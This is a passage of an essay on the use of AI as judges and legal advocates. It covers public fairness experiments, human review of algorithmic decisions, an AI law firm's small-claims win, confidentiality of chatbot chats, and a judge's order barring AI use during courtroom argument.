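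The experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. The algorithm in the stories never asked John a question, but an AI judge built on a language model could. Americans may also be unusually wary of algorithms as judges. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, a paper on Japanese jurors, cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters.

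### A human who signs the decision

Courts are more likely to give judges AI assistants than to replace them with AI. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people to test an arrangement in which a human judge sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. The fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared, even when the human hardly examined the recommendation. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated such decisions much like those made by humans alone, though with only 264 participants the study could have missed a modest difference.

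An earlier experiment did find a drawback. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 Americans about a judge deciding bail or a sentence.

| How the judge decided | Procedural justice (1–5) | Words chosen to describe the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own expertise only | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.35 | 5.59 |
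| AI tool only | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The last column shows the number of positive words that participants picked from a list, minus the number of negative ones. The differences in the middle column are small, possibly because three of the four questions behind it were about judges in general rather than the judge in the story. The word counts suggest that people think less of a judge who consults AI, and much less of one who simply follows it.

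The results also differ by race in ways that are hard to interpret. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black Americans may welcome AI as a limit on judges' discretion. Their Black participants did give higher fairness ratings overall, but the effect of AI on those ratings did not differ significantly between racial groups when bail and sentencing were combined. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar announcement for the 2026 research, describes a smaller gap between human and AI judges among Black participants than among white ones. Yet adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants and only partly for Black liberals, perhaps because people who distrust human judges have less reason to be reassured by a human reviewer.

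Because people were as satisfied with a cursory review as with a careful one, token oversight could make a flawed automated process look legitimate, a danger Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call "human-washing." The danger resembles MacCoun's story of the judge in the empty courtroom. A court can't use fairness ratings to decide how carefully its judges should check an algorithm if more careful checking hardly changes the ratings.

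### Much less evidence about advocates

John Smith has no lawyer in any of the stories by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia. Comparable experiments on AI advocates are hard to find, and the available evidence is mostly opinion.

The American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) could imagine AI summarizing testimony or drafting a closing statement. They were more doubtful about AI making emotional arguments in court or talking with clients. One said that people don't want to tell a computer "their deepest, darkest secrets." This is plausible, but it is a lawyer's view of what clients want, and lawyers have an interest in clients preferring human lawyers.

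Members of the public surveyed in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) disagreed about using AI. One respondent would "never rely on it in a legal dispute," while another would use it to catch points people had overlooked. Refusing AI in a survey has no consequences, and someone facing eviction next week without a lawyer might choose differently.

The research on AI judges is a poor guide to how litigants would react to AI advocates, because its participants are onlookers. In LaTour's study, observers cared about having two attorneys, while the accused also wanted to choose their own. If people react to AI in the same way, the public might approve of a court that assigned every poor defendant an AI advocate, while the defendants might find it little better than having no advocate. Researchers could test this by randomly offering people with small claims an AI advocate, a human advocate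 or no help, and then asking them how fair the process was.

### The freelancer's unpaid fees

Of the dignity claims, an AI advocate can most easily satisfy the one about helping people use their legal rights.

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant in England, said that a hospitality business had not paid her. She turned to Garfield AI, a law firm that works through an AI system and that the regulator of English solicitors approved in 2025. According to Law Gazette, she used it to write the letters sent before a lawsuit, to prepare and issue the claim, and to contest a counterclaim. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reports that no lawyer handled the work before trial. In June 2026 she won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court, and the court dismissed the counterclaim.

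Shortly before the trial, however, the firm hired a junior barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. The business had a barrister too. The hearing took three hours in May, with several witnesses and extensive cross-examination. The case shows that an AI system can prepare a claim well enough for a barrister to win with it, but not whether an AI advocate could question a witness. One victory is also too little evidence to judge how well the firm prepares its cases in general.

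It still helped Taquidir. A lawyer's fees could have used up much of a £7,000 claim, and many people in her position would have given up. The tenant whose heating failed could gain even more. If she described her situation to a chatbot, it might well tell her that she is allowed to withhold rent. That would help her more than a right to hire a lawyer she can't afford.

### Loyalty and secrets

The argument from legal rights requires a loyal advocate as well as a competent one. A human lawyer is not allowed to represent both the bank and the tenant in an eviction case, but the same AI model can advise both of them at once, and the judge may be using it too. If the conversations are separate, each copy can still be entirely loyal to its own side.

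The bigger risk is that the company running the model could restrict which arguments the model makes against certain parties, or hand over a client's records, and the client would be unlikely to notice. Nobody can disbar a model, so a person or a firm has to owe the client the duties that a lawyer normally owes. Taquidir had a regulated law firm to hold responsible, unlike most people who ask a general chatbot for legal advice.

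Chatbots currently do worst on confidentiality. Scarcella (2026) reports in *The Jury's Still Out on AI* that a federal judge in New York refused to let a defendant keep his AI chats from prosecutors. Lawyers have since warned clients that prosecutors or opponents in civil cases could demand such conversations.

This matters for Freedman's argument about trust. If the innocent man in his robbery example had confided in a chatbot instead of his lawyer, the prosecutor might have read his admission to the jury. Legislatures or courts could solve this problem by protecting conversations with chatbots as they protect those with lawyers, whereas making the model smarter would not solve it. A client who uses AI through a law firm may already have a better claim to that legal protection.

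### Whether the story is still the client's

In some respects, an AI system could be a good interpreter, in Luban's sense, for people who can't tell a court their own story. It can turn a confused account into one a court can use, in the client's own language, and she can correct the draft as often as she likes. It could also include the arguments that David Barnes wanted in his appeal but his lawyer left out.

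But a model that lacks a detail may fill the gap with what usually happens in such cases. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026), in *The biased co-counsel*, had ChatGPT-5 act as a defense attorney in a sexual assault case under Greek law. They found that it could argue persuasively, but that its output showed cultural and social biases throughout. Human lawyers also appeal to stereotypes about men and women. A defense built on stereotypes does not tell the defendant's story, even if it wins. Human and AI advocates could guard against this by including only facts the client would swear to.

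In 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an appeal in a New York court, had an AI avatar begin his oral argument. He had thought it would present the argument well, according to Fortune's *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (2025). A judge had him turn it off and told him to stand up and use his five minutes himself.

If the words were Dewald's, the avatar was arguably only a substitute for his voice, and stopping it did not protect his dignity. The judge had a better reason to object if the avatar could only deliver a prepared speech. Patrice (2025) argues in *Appellant Sends AI Avatar To Oral Argument* that people without lawyers do better in person, because judges' questions will probably draw out a better case than the script contains.

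### Judge Rosenstengel's order

In November 2026, Tom Applewhite used a chatbot to answer a judge's questions in a federal court in East St. Louis, Illinois. He was the lawyer for a worker suing his employer in a disability case. Whenever Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked a question, he typed on his phone, waited and read out the reply. Some of the pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to 伊文 (2026), in *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官*, a Chinese news report on the court's order. The judge told him to argue the case himself, but he went on using the chatbot.

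On November 30, Rosenstengel barred lawyers and people who represent themselves from using AI while presenting an argument in her court or during a trial, though they may still use it to prepare. She did not punish Applewhite, but she wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). Applewhite replied that he had used AI responsibly. His system was offline and drew on ten years of case records, and he argued that such tools help workers, who are usually the weaker side.

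The judge complained partly about loyalty. She saw no sign that Applewhite had considered whether the arguments "served his client's interests" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*). A client pays a lawyer for that judgment. If the lawyer only reads answers aloud, nobody in the room is exercising it for the client, however good the answers are. The judge also noted that chatbots are not licensed lawyers and can't take on a lawyer's duties.

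Other American judges have chosen milder rules. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes orders in which judges ask lawyers to disclose their use of AI, or remind them that a federal rule already requires them to vouch for the legal and factual basis of what they tell the court. That requirement works better for written filings, which a lawyer has time to check, than for an answer that appears on a phone during a hearing.

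The ban is harder to justify when it applies to people without lawyers. Applewhite gave up skills he was supposed to have, but a person who represents herself may never have had them. Under Rosenstengel's rule, someone like Clarence Gideon could ask a chatbot for advice the night before court, but not when the judge raised a point he hadn't expected. A court that takes away this help has a stronger duty to provide some other kind, such as a lawyer or a judge who asks the right questions.

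A good argument on the other side is that if a litigant reads out answers she doesn't understand, the court hears the chatbot's case instead of hers, and she can't say whether it is true. The problem is most serious for facts. The tenant should say in her own words when the heating failed, but looking up the name of the law that protects her doesn't harm her dignity. A narrower rule could require people without lawyers to answer factual questions unaided and let them openly consult AI about the law.

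### Whether the listener must be human

According to an article in The Nation (2026) attacking robot judges, they are "not deliberating; they're just computing" and can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. That prediction about feelings does not fit well with the experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, whose participants thought a hearing made an algorithm's decision fairer. Whether courts owe people a human judge anyway depends on what a hearing is for.

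Fuller thought that a court is defined by the chance it gives people to present "proofs and reasoned arguments" for a decision in their favor. On his view, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't hold a hearing. Solum similarly requires a judge who might change her mind. Researchers can partly test whether an AI judge meets these requirements by running the same case with and without a person's statement and seeing whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a human judge in a real case. The AI judges that Suttle and Lillis tested responded to the order of the arguments as well as to their content, so they were only partly responding to reasons.

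An AI judge that took account of a litigant's arguments might satisfy Waldron, but Duff's idea of a trial as calling someone to answer is more demanding, because it suggests that the defendant answers to a person. A community can ask its questions through a machine, just as it can summon a defendant with a printed letter, but if no person ever takes in his reply, it is doubtful that the community has called him to account. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, argues more broadly that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible, even when an AI system sounds just like a judge.

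Paar's conclusion seems too broad to cover John Smith's dispute over his camera. Smith wants to know whether the lens has a smudge and whether he will get his money back. If an AI arbitrator considers his photographs, explains its decision and lets him appeal to a person, it is hard to see how the process violates his dignity.

The manslaughter sentence is different because the court is condemning John and may imprison him for 15 years. It must consider, among other things, whether he acted under great personal stress. Duff's argument applies here because people express blame to one another. In the first experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, the gap was about as large for the camera as for the sentence, but participants' ratings don't settle what a court owes someone it punishes.

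If John is entitled to have a human listen to him at sentencing, a judge who glances at an algorithm's recommendation and approves it has not given him that, even if the public considers the procedure fair. The court could have the judge hear John and write down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before she sees the recommendation. She could still change her mind afterward, but she would have to say why.
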